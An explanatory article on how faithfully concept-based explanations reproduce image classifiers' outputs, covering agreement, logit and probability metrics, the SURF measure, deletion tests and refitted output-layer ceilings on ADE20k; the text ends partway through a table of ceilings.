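# How much of a neural network's behaviour concept-based explanations can reproduce, and how this varies across datasets

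## Concept-based explanations and the datasets used to make them

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms of properties that people can name. When a network labels a photograph "bedroom", the explanation might list the bed and the window blind as evidence for that label and a coffee table as evidence against it. The network's own computation uses millions of numbers learned in training, which are hard for people to read. Concepts are appealing because they put some of this computation into ordinary words. Researchers developed the approach mainly on image classifiers, networks that take in a picture and return one class from a fixed list.

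### From photograph to predicted class

ResNet18, a fairly small image network used in much of this research, passes a photograph through a stack of layers and ends with 512 numbers. Each of these is a feature, which means any number the network computes internally, or a direction in the space of such numbers. A feature may not correspond to anything a person could name.

A second and much simpler step turns the features into a decision. The last layer, the output layer, holds one weight per feature for every class. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write the score of class *k* as

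score of class *k* = *w*ₖ · *a* + *b*ₖ

where *a* is the list of features, *w*ₖ the list of weights for that class and *b*ₖ the constant. Suppose there were only two features, with values 2 and 1. If the bedroom weights were 1.5 and −0.5, the kitchen weights 0.5 and 1, and both constants zero, bedroom would score 2.5 and kitchen 2, and the network would output "bedroom". Such scores are called logits. A fixed function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one, but it keeps their order, so the class with the highest logit is also the most probable one.

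The output layer is easy to follow because it is a weighted sum, but the 512 features it adds up are hard to interpret. If we could replace those features with a list of nameable properties and keep the weighted sum, a person could check the result by hand.

### One explanation in full

A concept is a property a person can name, such as "bed" or "striped", marked present or absent in an image. Examples are enough to define one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that a set of pictures of hairstyles and textures can define "curly". To connect concepts with a trained network, researchers need a probe dataset, which is a collection of images with concept labels. They run the network on these images, record its predictions and look for a relation between the predictions and the labels.

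*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes one such explanation in full. The explanation expresses a scene-classification network's prediction of "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 concepts.

| Size of weight | Raises the bedroom score | Lowers the bedroom score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | bed | |
| 1.5 | | coffee table |
| 1.3 | sky | sofa |
| 1.0 | | drinking glass |
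| 0.9 | | sconce, television |
| 0.8 | windowpane | chair |
| 0.7 | blind, fan | |
| 0.6 | | armchair, sink, switch |
| 0.5 | box | ottoman, paper, plate |
| 0.4 | bottle, cushion | bag, bowl, tray |
| 0.3 | chest of drawers, clock, pot | chandelier, curtain, table, wall |
| 0.2 | book, carpet, ceiling | fireplace, telephone |
| 0.1 | | flower, spotlight |

A photograph that shows a bed, a windowpane, a curtain and a wall scores 4.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 4.4, leaving aside any constant. Adding a sofa, a coffee table and a television to the same room lowers the score to 0.7. Every other scene class has its own weights, and the class with the highest score is the explanation's prediction.

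The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a weighted sum to a yes-or-no outcome. Here the inputs are the concept labels that people gave the probe images, and the outcome is the network's prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues add a penalty on the total size of the weights, which shortens the list of concepts by pushing many weights to exactly zero. A list of 37 concepts is still long for a human reader. The researchers offered participants explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and told them how often each version matched the network. Of the participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

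Some of the weights look odd. Sky, for example, counts in favour of a bedroom, and more heavily than a windowpane does. Perhaps many of the bedrooms in the probe dataset have a view, or perhaps the weight is an accident of which photographs the dataset contains. The regression gives weight to any concept that correlates with the prediction once the other concepts are included, so it cannot distinguish a concept the network responds to from one that merely tends to be present.

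### Output, label and computation

The bedroom sum is an example of a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the network's output from the explanation's concepts or features. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a specified dataset. The simplest measure of fidelity is the number of images on which the two choose the same class.

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the network, so it differs from accuracy, which compares an output with the truth. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary network trained to name bird species got 17.5% of the test photographs wrong. A surrogate that always named the right bird would match this network on only 82.5% of the photographs, and it would fail to explain the network's mistakes, which are where an explanation is most wanted. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would repeat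 every mistake. For this reason, *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fits its regression to the class the network predicts rather than the true class.

Fidelity is harder to distinguish from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects the computation the network performs. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness this way but test for it by checking whether a surrogate reproduces the network's outputs. The test is reasonable because an explanation that fails it has left something out, but an unfaithful explanation can still pass, since different computations can produce identical outputs.

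In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied a random rotation to the activations of a 256-neuron layer in a scene classifier, so that each new neuron was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts matched by individual neurons fell by 80%. Yet if the next layer reverses the rotation, the network's output stays the same on every image. A list of what each neuron detects could therefore be right about the original network but wrong about the rotated one, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

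*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense, to describe concept scores that recover the true concepts on the images of the task at hand. For example, a "yellow belly" score is faithful if it reflects whether the image shows a yellow belly, regardless of which class the network predicts.

### Five forms of explanation

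The most direct form is regression on concept labels, which produced the bedroom sum. The regression is fitted to the network's predictions and doesn't use its features. ELUDE starts with the same regression, then adds a small number of unnamed features to account for what the labels don't explain.

Bau and colleagues' NetDissect method labels individual neurons. It finds the image regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% across the probe dataset, then compares them with the regions that annotators marked for each concept. If the shared area is more than 4% of the combined area, the neuron counts as a detector and is labelled with the best-matching concept. Four percent is a low threshold, but Bau and colleagues found that using other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks.

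TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) represents a concept as a direction in activation space instead of as a neuron. Kim and colleagues fit a boundary between the activations for a concept's example images and those for random images, and use the direction perpendicular to it as the concept vector. The score for "striped" and "zebra" is the share of zebra pictures whose zebra logit rises when their activations move slightly in the striped direction. A random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores are consistent.

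In Interpretable Basis Decomposition, Zhou and colleagues rewrite the output-layer weights for a class as a sum of concept vectors, each with a positive coefficient, plus a remainder that no concept in their dictionary covers. For one photograph that the network classified as a living room, the concept "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while the remainder contributed 40.2%.

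A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and then predicts the class from those predictions alone, so a user can correct a wrong concept and see how the predicted class changes. Koh and colleagues' version requires concept labels during training. Post-hoc bottlenecks, which Schmalwasser and colleagues examine, leave a trained network unchanged and fit the concept step on top of its features.

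Fidelity is easier to measure for some of these explanations than for others. A regression gives a predicted class for every image, and so does a basis decomposition, with or without its remainder. NetDissect and TCAV produce labels and sensitivities but no prediction, so measuring their fidelity requires a surrogate. A bottleneck model also needs a fidelity check, even though its output already passes through its concepts, because its concept scores are usually continuous numbers, where a person would say yes or no. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore treat a trained bottleneck as another network to explain.

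### Where the concept labels come from

The scene classifiers in these experiments were mostly trained on Places365, a collection of 1,803,460 training photographs in 365 categories such as kitchen and coast. Each photograph has one scene label and no list of the objects in it. The labels took little work to make, because crowd workers went through pictures in batches of 750 and pressed a key to say whether each one showed the category in question (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016, *Places*).

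Concept labels take far more work. ADE20k, a set of about 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes, has an outline and a name for every object, and often for the object's parts. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that a single expert annotator drew all the outlines, an average of 29 per image. At that rate, the training photographs of Places365 would need about 52 million outlines.

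The labels in ADE20k also depend on judgment. The same annotator relabelled 61 of the images six months later and gave 82.4% of the pixels the same label as before. Some of the differences were in naming, since a big car could be labelled "car" one time and "truck" the other. Two experienced outside annotators differed from the original annotator on 58.5% and 75% of pixels, largely because they left objects out. Kumar and Ahuja call concept annotation "costly and subjective", and ADE20k fits both descriptions.

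Pascal is the other common source of object and part labels. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues use as a probe dataset has 10,103 images, and its scenes centre on 20 kinds of object. ADE20k and Pascal are both part of Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled for NetDissect by merging them with collections of materials and textures and adding colour names automatically. Broden has 1,197 concepts, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer account of the same work. Some of the labels rest on very few images, because a concept needed only ten examples to be included.

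Among these datasets, only CUB has both class labels and concept labels for the same photographs. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species and had crowd workers mark 312 attributes, such as belly colour, on each. Because the workers' answers were noisy, Koh and colleagues kept only 112 attributes and gave every picture of a species the majority label for that species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having black wings. These concept labels therefore describe the species, and only indirectly the bird in the picture.

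Except for a few small collections like this one, the datasets used to train networks have no concept labels, because labelling is still expensive. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists the need to label every image as a main limitation of bottleneck models. Researchers can generate the labels with a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures together with text, but it may make consistent mistakes, such as reporting clouds wherever there is sky. More often they borrow a dataset that already has labels, and Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that researchers have chosen datasets almost entirely by whether labels were available. An explanation of a network trained on Places365 is therefore fitted to ADE20k or Pascal, and the choice between them can change the explanation a good deal.

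An explanation like the bedroom sum therefore has two disadvantages that may limit how much of the network's output it can reproduce. First, it reduces a photograph to 37 yes-or-no facts, so two rooms with the same listed objects get the same total even if the network calls one a bedroom and the other a hotel room. Second, its weights come from photographs unlike those used to train the network.

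## How fidelity is measured

A surrogate can match a network by predicting the same class, giving each class a similar logit, or giving each class a similar probability. Researchers measure each of these separately, and a surrogate that scores well on one measure can score badly on another.

### Agreement

The simplest measure is agreement:

agreement = (inputs on which both choose the same class) / (all inputs)

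Top-1 agreement between the surrogate and the network runs from 0 to 1. Some papers call it "top-1 accuracy", although it compares the surrogate's answers with the network's rather than with the true labels. It depends only on the top class, so a surrogate gets the same credit for matching the network's choice of "bedroom" whether the network gave that class a probability of 99% or 40%, and it loses nothing by putting the other 364 scene classes in the wrong order.

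Agreement can also be high for a trivial reason. If the network outputs "bedroom" for 85% of the probe images, a surrogate that always answers "bedroom" reaches 85% without using any concepts. A simple correction takes away what this constant guess would earn:

corrected agreement = (agreement − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share of inputs in the class that the network predicts most often. A perfect surrogate scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. Anything worse than the constant guess is negative, down to −*m*/(1 − *m*).

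The correction matters most when comparing datasets. An agreement of 90% falls to 0.33 if *m* is 85%, while an agreement of 70% stays at 0.70 if the predictions are spread evenly over 365 classes. On a single dataset, the correction only changes the scale, so it can't change which of two surrogates scores higher. It still ignores differences below the top class. It also becomes erratic as *m* approaches 1. At *m* = 98%, one more match in a hundred images raises the score by 0.5.

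### Logits and probabilities

Explained variance, written *R*², compares the logits themselves:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the network's logit for a class, *ŷ* is the surrogate's, and *ȳ* is the network's average logit for that class over the dataset. The sums run over all inputs and all classes. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always outputs each class's average logit scores 0. Scores can fall below 0 without limit.

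All classes count equally in these sums, so with hundreds of classes, most of *R*² comes from classes that were never likely predictions. *R*² also falls for errors that don't affect the predicted probabilities. For example, adding 5 to every logit of an image can greatly lower *R*², but it leaves the probabilities unchanged because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

A reported *R*² measures how well a surrogate predicts its target, which may not be the classifier's output. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) reports an *R*² of 0.85 for concept explanations of retinal photographs. Its surrogate, an ensemble of decision trees, predicts how the concept scores shift when the researchers alter parts of the picture. This *R*² does not measure how well the concepts would reproduce a classifier's logits.

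The remaining option is to compare the probabilities. For one input, the distance between the network's probabilities *p* and the surrogate's *p̂* is

distance = ½ Σ |*p* − *p̂*|

summed over the classes, and the score for a dataset is the average over its inputs. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one list into the other. If the network gives three classes 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the surrogate gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the distance is 0.3.

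The distance barely changes even when the surrogate makes large errors in the logits of unlikely classes, because the softmax pushes those classes' probabilities towards zero. The distance is also sensitive to the overall size of the logits. Halving all of the surrogate's logits doesn't change which class it picks for any input, but makes it look much less certain than the network.

### An example with two surrogates

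Suppose a network sorts photographs into bedrooms, kitchens and offices, and we test two surrogates on four photographs. The fourth photograph shows a studio apartment with a bed and a cooker, and the network's highest logits for it are close together. Each cell lists the logits for bedroom, kitchen and office, in that order.

| Photograph | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
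| 1. Bedroom | 4, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 0 |
| 2. Bedroom with a desk | 4, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 1 |
| 3. Kitchen | 0, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 1 |
| 4. Studio apartment | 2.2, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2.2, 0 |

Surrogate A always picks the network's class, but it gives that class a score of 1 and every other class 0. Surrogate B copies every logit exactly except for the studio apartment, where it swaps two nearly equal logits.

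| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100% | 75% | A |
| Corrected agreement | 1 | 0 | A |
| *R*² on logits | −0.72 | 0.996 | B |
| Average probability distance | 0.32 | 0.02 | B |

Surrogate B's corrected agreement is 0, the same as for a rule that always answers "bedroom", because the network gives that answer on three photographs out of four. But B goes wrong on only one photograph, to which the network gives a 52% chance of being a bedroom and a 42% chance of being a kitchen. Surrogate A has a perfect agreement score but would be useless to anyone who wanted to know which photographs were close calls.

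Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures "rank-non-equivalent" if they can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove that any two of three common measures can disagree in this way for explanations that pick out important words or pixels. They argue that the choice of measure is therefore never neutral and must be justified by how the explanation will be used. For concept-based explanations, this means that someone who wants to predict the network's label should measure agreement, and someone who wants to know its confidence should compare probabilities.

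### The completeness score

An early attempt to put a number on concept explanations came from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They asked whether a set of concepts contains enough information to recover the network's decisions. Their completeness score is

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − *r*) / (accuracy of the network − *r*)

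where *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. To find the best accuracy, they train a mapping from the concept scores back to the network's features, then let the rest of the network turn those features into a class. The mapping in their experiments is a small network with 500 hidden units. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and 1 means that they support the same accuracy as the full network.

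Both accuracies in this formula are measured against the true labels rather than the network's own predictions, which is a serious weakness in a measure of fidelity. On a collection of film reviews, for example, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a network that was 90% accurate. If random guessing gets half of the reviews right, the version of the network that relies on these concepts is about 88.8% accurate. But if this version and the original network made mistakes on entirely different reviews, they would agree on only 78.8% of the collection.

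The score can exceed 1. If the true label of the studio apartment is "kitchen", surrogate B gets all four photographs right and the network gets three. If B is the best surrogate its concepts allow and *r* is one third, the completeness of those concepts is 1.6.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts and can't always be divided among them. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present. Each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the output, so the incomplete set scores 0 although every concept in it matters. Adding the last concept raises the score to 1.

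For one yes-or-no concept and two classes, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives the best achievable match with the network's predictions directly, without training a mapping. Suppose the concept is present in 40% of inputs, and the network predicts "yes" on 90% of those and on 20% of the rest. The best rule is to predict "yes" when the concept is present and "no" when it is absent, which matches the network on 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84% of inputs. With more concepts, or with continuous concept scores, researchers have to fit a mapping, and the score then depends on how flexible that mapping is.

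### A surrogate and a metric

Kumar and Ahuja bring these measures under a single definition. An explanation *E* turns an input *x* into concepts and their importances, a surrogate *s* turns those into an output, and a metric *d* compares that output with the network's:

faithfulness of *E* = ∫ *d*(network(*x*), *s*(*E*(*x*))) d*x*

An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the network's output on every possible input. No one can test every input, so in practice researchers average over a test set instead of integrating over all inputs. The result depends on their choice of *s* and *d* as well as on the explanation.

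They set three requirements for these choices. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a person would do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation is complicated, the prediction is still hard to understand. The surrogate should also use every part of the explanation, since an error in an unused part would not affect the score. And the metric should cover all the classes, including those that neither the surrogate nor the network chose.

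Earlier measures fail these requirements. Yeh and colleagues' mapping has about a million trained weights in Kumar and Ahuja's experiments. The measure that comes with ICE, a method for discovering concepts, also rebuilds the network's features from the concepts and passes them through the original output layer. Neither measure uses the importance the explanation assigns to each concept, and both score only the top class or the true class.

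Their own measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), starts from the output layer. One can split a class's weights there into a direction and a length. For the weights 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the direction is 0.6 and 0.8. If the two features are 2 and 1, the direction gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and multiplying by the length gives 10, the same as 3 × 2 + 4 × 1. The direction plays the part of a concept, and the length plays the part of its importance. SURF's surrogate has the same form, with the explanation's own concepts and importances in place of the weights:

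*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · *c*ᵢₖ

where *c*ᵢₖ is the strength of the *k*-th concept for class *i* in the input, and αᵢₖ is the importance of that concept. Nothing in it needs training. Two metrics then compare the result with the network over *n* inputs and *C* classes:

logit error = (1/*nC*) Σ |*y* − *ŷ*|

probability error = (1/2*n*) Σ |*p* − *p̂*|

The probability error is the average total variation distance described above, which Kumar and Ahuja describe as an earth mover's distance with a constant cost. They use both metrics because each makes up for a weakness of the other. The logit error has no upper limit, varies with the scale of a network's logits and gives the predicted class no more weight than any other. The probability error stays between 0 and 1 but gives little weight to classes to which the network assigns a low probability. In the example with four photographs, surrogate A has a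 logit error of 1.27 and a probability error of 0.32, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for surrogate B.

### Testing the measures with random explanations

No one knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, which makes it hard to tell whether a measure works. Kumar and Ahuja therefore made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The network was a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into the 101 object classes of the Caltech-101 dataset. The perfect explanation consisted of the output layer's own directions and lengths, with one concept per class. For the second, they kept the directions but drew each importance at random between 0 and 1, and for the third, they also drew the directions at random. The table gives SURF's results, averaged over ten runs. The rank correlation shows how well the surrogate preserves the order of all the classes, from 1 for the same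 order to around 0 for an unrelated one.

| Explanation | Agreement | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 | 2.70 | 0.13 |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 | 0.00 |

With random importances, the surrogate still chose the network's class on 97.5% of the pictures, but its probabilities were almost entirely wrong. This is the same failure as surrogate A's, but in a real network. Anyone who looked only at agreement would conclude that these random importances were nearly right.

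In this table, the probability error barely distinguishes an explanation with the right directions but random importances from pure noise. It rises from 0 to 0.862 when only the importances are random, and to 0.883 when the directions are random too. Agreement separates these two cases easily. The likely reason is that the surrogate's logits were too small. The random importances were all below 1, and the surrogate's logit for the true class missed the network's by 83% of its size on average. The softmax spreads such small logits almost evenly over the classes. Multiplying all the logits by one well-chosen number would probably reduce the probability error somewhat, but it would leave the rank correlation unchanged.

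The older measures did worse on this check. ICE's measure gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances, because the measure never uses the importances. Yeh and colleagues' measure, with its mapping trained as in their original work, gave 9% agreement for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the fully random one. Poor training may partly explain the 9%, because Kumar and Ahuja started from a learning rate of 0.1, which is high for the training algorithm they used. The 97.6% is harder to explain this way, and it shows that a flexible mapping can reach high agreement even with random concept projections.

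SURF passes the check, but it gave a perfect score to the output layer itself, whose directions nobody has named. A low SURF error does not indicate whether people can understand the concepts, so Kumar and Ahuja ask researchers to report it together with a test of interpretability.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts without labels. CDISCO, ICE and CRAFT break down the features of each class's images into a few recurring patterns. C-SHAP, by Yeh and colleagues, looks for concepts with a high completeness score. MCD allows a concept to cover several directions at once. HU-MCD, which Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues introduced in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, does the same with image regions cut out by a segmentation model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express features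 as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Each method could use five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder had the same total, 505 directions shared among the 101 classes, with five active at a time. These are the results for the ResNet-50 on held-out pictures:

| Method | Agreement | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
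| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |

Four of the seven methods agree with the network on about 99% of the pictures, but their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.628. Even the sparse autoencoder puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful to the network.

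Kumar and Ahuja offer two reasons. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but the surrogate has to compute that class's logit for every image, so the "bedroom" concepts must also produce a sensible score for a picture of a kitchen. Second, most of the methods do not look for concepts that add up to the logits. MCD and HU-MCD account for the whole logit only by including a remainder that no one can interpret. Kumar and Ahuja set this remainder to zero in the test because a user would never see it.

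SURF uses importances as multipliers in a sum. ICE takes its importances from TCAV, whose scores are shares of images between 0 and 1 and weren't designed for this use. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the output-layer weights, so they are on the scale of the logits. Some of the gap between 0.628 and 0.426 may also come from this difference in units. By Kumar and Ahuja's standard, it is still a fault in ICE, because a user who sees only the concepts and importances can't work out the network's probabilities from them.

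The sparse autoencoder's lead also depends on the measure and the task. On an older network, VGG11, it had the lowest probability error (0.567 against 0.616 for ICE) but agreed with the network on only 62.4% of pictures, while ICE agreed on 93.7%. The two measures rank these methods in opposite orders, as they did surrogates A and B. On a third network, InceptionV3, the sparse autoencoder again had the lowest probability error (0.226), but MCD had the highest agreement (89.1%).

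MCD did best at predicting face attributes, with a logit error of 2.83 against 3.16 for the sparse autoencoder. For age estimation, only the sparse autoencoder and CDISCO were usable. The sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. Even the smaller difference is large, given that the network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years from the true age.

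Adding concepts does not reliably bring the surrogate closer to the network. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and C-SHAP improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off. A regression could give a useless new concept a weight of zero, so extra concepts would never worsen its fit to the data it was fitted on. SURF has no such step and uses the importances as given.

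Grobrügge and colleagues reported, based on a deletion test, that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. When fidelity is measured with SURF in the same experiment, this holds only for small numbers of concepts, and MCD becomes more faithful as the number grows.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test needs no separate surrogate. It removes concepts from an input, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and records the network's output after each removal. If the explanation is right, the output should collapse quickly. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, write the score for pixels in a form that also works for *K* concepts:

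deletion score = (1/*K*) Σₛ *v*(*s*)

where *v*(*s*) is the output for the original class after *s* removals, and *s* runs from 0 to *K*. If *v* is a probability, the score lies between 0 and about 1, and lower is better. Some researchers measure the area above the curve, as *FACE* (2025) does, and then higher is better. An insertion test runs the other way, starting from nothing and adding concepts.

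Suppose a bed contributes 4 points to a bedroom score, a window 1 and a lamp 0.5. Removing them in that order gives scores of 5.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and a deletion score of 2.5. The reverse order gives 5.5, 5, 4 and 0, and a deletion score of 4.8. An explanation that rated the three at 100, 2 and 1 would also score 2.5, because the deletion score depends only on the order. A deletion test can therefore show that the bed matters most, but not whether the stated importances add up to a value close to the network's output.

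Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for two other reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Researchers have painted the relevant pixels grey, filled them in from their surroundings, masked them, set network weights to zero, or set the concept's own score to zero. Any of these may leave some of the concept behind or damage other concepts. Second, a deletion can produce an input, or a set of features, unlike anything in the training data. A network's output can be erratic in these cases, so a sharp drop may have little to do with the concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on features it should not have used.

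Researchers who use removal tests have documented the same problems. Blücher and colleagues used four versions of the test to compare three popular methods for scoring pixels. One method, integrated gradients, came first in two versions and last in the other two. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a completely random explainer sometimes gets a better score on ordinary removal tests than one that matches the known right answer.

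Both groups propose fixes. Blücher and colleagues combine the results of removing the most influential pixels first and the least influential first, and obtain consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing them. This is an improvement, but consistent rankings can still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the network on randomly masked inputs, so that inputs with parts removed resemble its training data, and limit how much the test removes. They checked this test on explainers they had made progressively worse with random noise, and it recovered the correct order better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. The drawback is that the fine-tuned network differs somewhat from the one being explained.

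Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) give the best defence of deletion tests for concepts in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They remove a concept by setting its score to zero in the features just before the output layer. The class score is a weighted sum of these features, so removing a concept subtracts exactly its contribution. They prove that four common ways of computing importance, including integrated gradients, give the best possible deletion and insertion scores at this layer.

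This answers much of the objection about unrealistic inputs, because a weighted sum works the same way everywhere. It only partly answers the question of whether concepts can be deleted cleanly. If the directions for "bed" and "pillow" overlap, removing one leaves part of it in the other. The test also starts from features rebuilt out of the concepts, so anything the concepts fail to capture is missing before the first deletion. A set of concepts that captures little of the network could therefore still get the best possible score for ranking its concepts by importance.

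SURF can measure that loss, but it also works only at the final layer, because its surrogate assumes that the logits are a weighted sum of the concepts. Concepts from earlier layers affect the logits through nonlinear steps, a case Kumar and Ahuja leave to future work. Deletion tests can still be run on earlier layers, but the objection about erratic outputs fully applies there. A more complex surrogate could imitate the remaining layers, but it would be too complicated for a person to work through by hand.

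## Estimating a ceiling by refitting the output layer

Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate how closely a surrogate can match a network on a given probe dataset. They fit a surrogate that can use all of the network's own features instead of a list of concepts, and the agreement it reaches is the refitted ceiling. Without this estimate, we can't tell whether a surrogate that matches the network on 60% of the dataset is a poor explanation or about as good as any surrogate fitted to those photographs could be.

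### The procedure

Ramaswamy and colleagues introduced the procedure in *ELUDE* and used it again in the appendix to *Overlooked Factors*. The steps below apply it to the ResNet18 that classifies photographs into 365 scene categories, with ADE20k as the probe dataset.

1. Run the network on the 19,733 ADE20k photographs. For each one, record the 512 features and the predicted class.
2. Split the photographs at random into 11,839 for training, 3,947 for tuning the settings and 3,947 for scoring.
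3. Discard the output layer and leave the layers that compute the features as they are.
4. Train a new output layer on the training photographs, with the features as input and the recorded class as the target. The new layer has 365 × 513 = 187,245 weights and constants, and it keeps none of the old values.
5. Count how often the new layer picks the recorded class on the scoring photographs.

The answer in this case is 75.7%. The true scene labels play no part in it, and neither do the concept labels.

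The new layer can differ from the old one, even though a weighted sum of the same features produced the targets. Training uses only the winning class for each photograph, and many different sets of weights give the same winning classes on a limited set of photographs. In the two-feature network from the first example, the bedroom weights were 1.5 and −0.5 and the kitchen weights were 0.5 and 1, so the network outputs "bedroom" whenever the first feature is more than 1.5 times the second. If the training photographs are a bedroom with features 2 and 1 and a kitchen with features 1 and 2, a new layer that outputs "bedroom" whenever the first feature is larger matches the original network on both. On a third photograph, with features 1.2 and 1, the new layer outputs "bedroom" but the original network outputs "kitchen".

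More photographs close to the boundary would correct this error, but a probe dataset has few of them. The original output layer learned from about 4,900 photographs per scene. The new one has 32 per scene on average, spread very unevenly, because the network predicts only 121 of the 365 scenes more than 25 times on ADE20k.

### Why the features should do better than the concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue for the ceiling by imagining a classifier trained to imitate the network on the probe dataset. A classifier that uses only the labelled concepts is much like a concept-based explanation. One that uses the features has far richer information but still fails to copy the network perfectly, which they attribute to differences between the probe dataset and the original training data. An explanation restricted to concepts is limited by the same differences and has less information, so it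 should not score higher. They conclude that the probe dataset sets "a strict upper bound" on how much of the network anyone can explain with it.

The argument is easiest to follow with an assumption that ELUDE makes explicit, which is that the features encode the concepts linearly. In other words, a weighted sum of the features gives the value of each concept. Write *f* for the list of features, *c* for the list of concepts and *M* for the table of weights that turns one into the other. Then

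*c* = *M f*, so *W c* = (*W M*) *f*

for any weights *W* that an explanation puts on its concepts. Suppose "bed" is 0.5 times the first feature, and "sofa" is the first feature minus the second. An explanation that scores bedrooms as 4.2 × bed − 1.3 × sofa is then the same as 0.8 times the first feature plus 1.3 times the second. Every explanation of this kind is therefore already among the layers that the refitting could have chosen, and the best of those layers must do at least as well.

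Training on a few thousand photographs may not find the best possible output layer. The discarded layer would score 100% on any probe dataset, so the refitted layer's score may not be a true upper bound.

### The published ceilings

Ramaswamy and colleagues have published five ceilings. The scene classifiers are all versions of a ResNet18 trained on Places365.

| Network being explained | Classes | Probe dataset | Photographs | Used for scoring | Refitted ceiling | Year |
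|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, indoor or outdoor | 2 | ADE20k | 19,733 | 3,947 | 97.7% | 2022 |
| ResNet18, scene groups | 16 | ADE20k | 19,733 | 3,947 | 78.0% | 2022 |
| ResNet18, scenes | 365 | ADE20k | 19,733 | 3,947 | 75.7% | 2023 |
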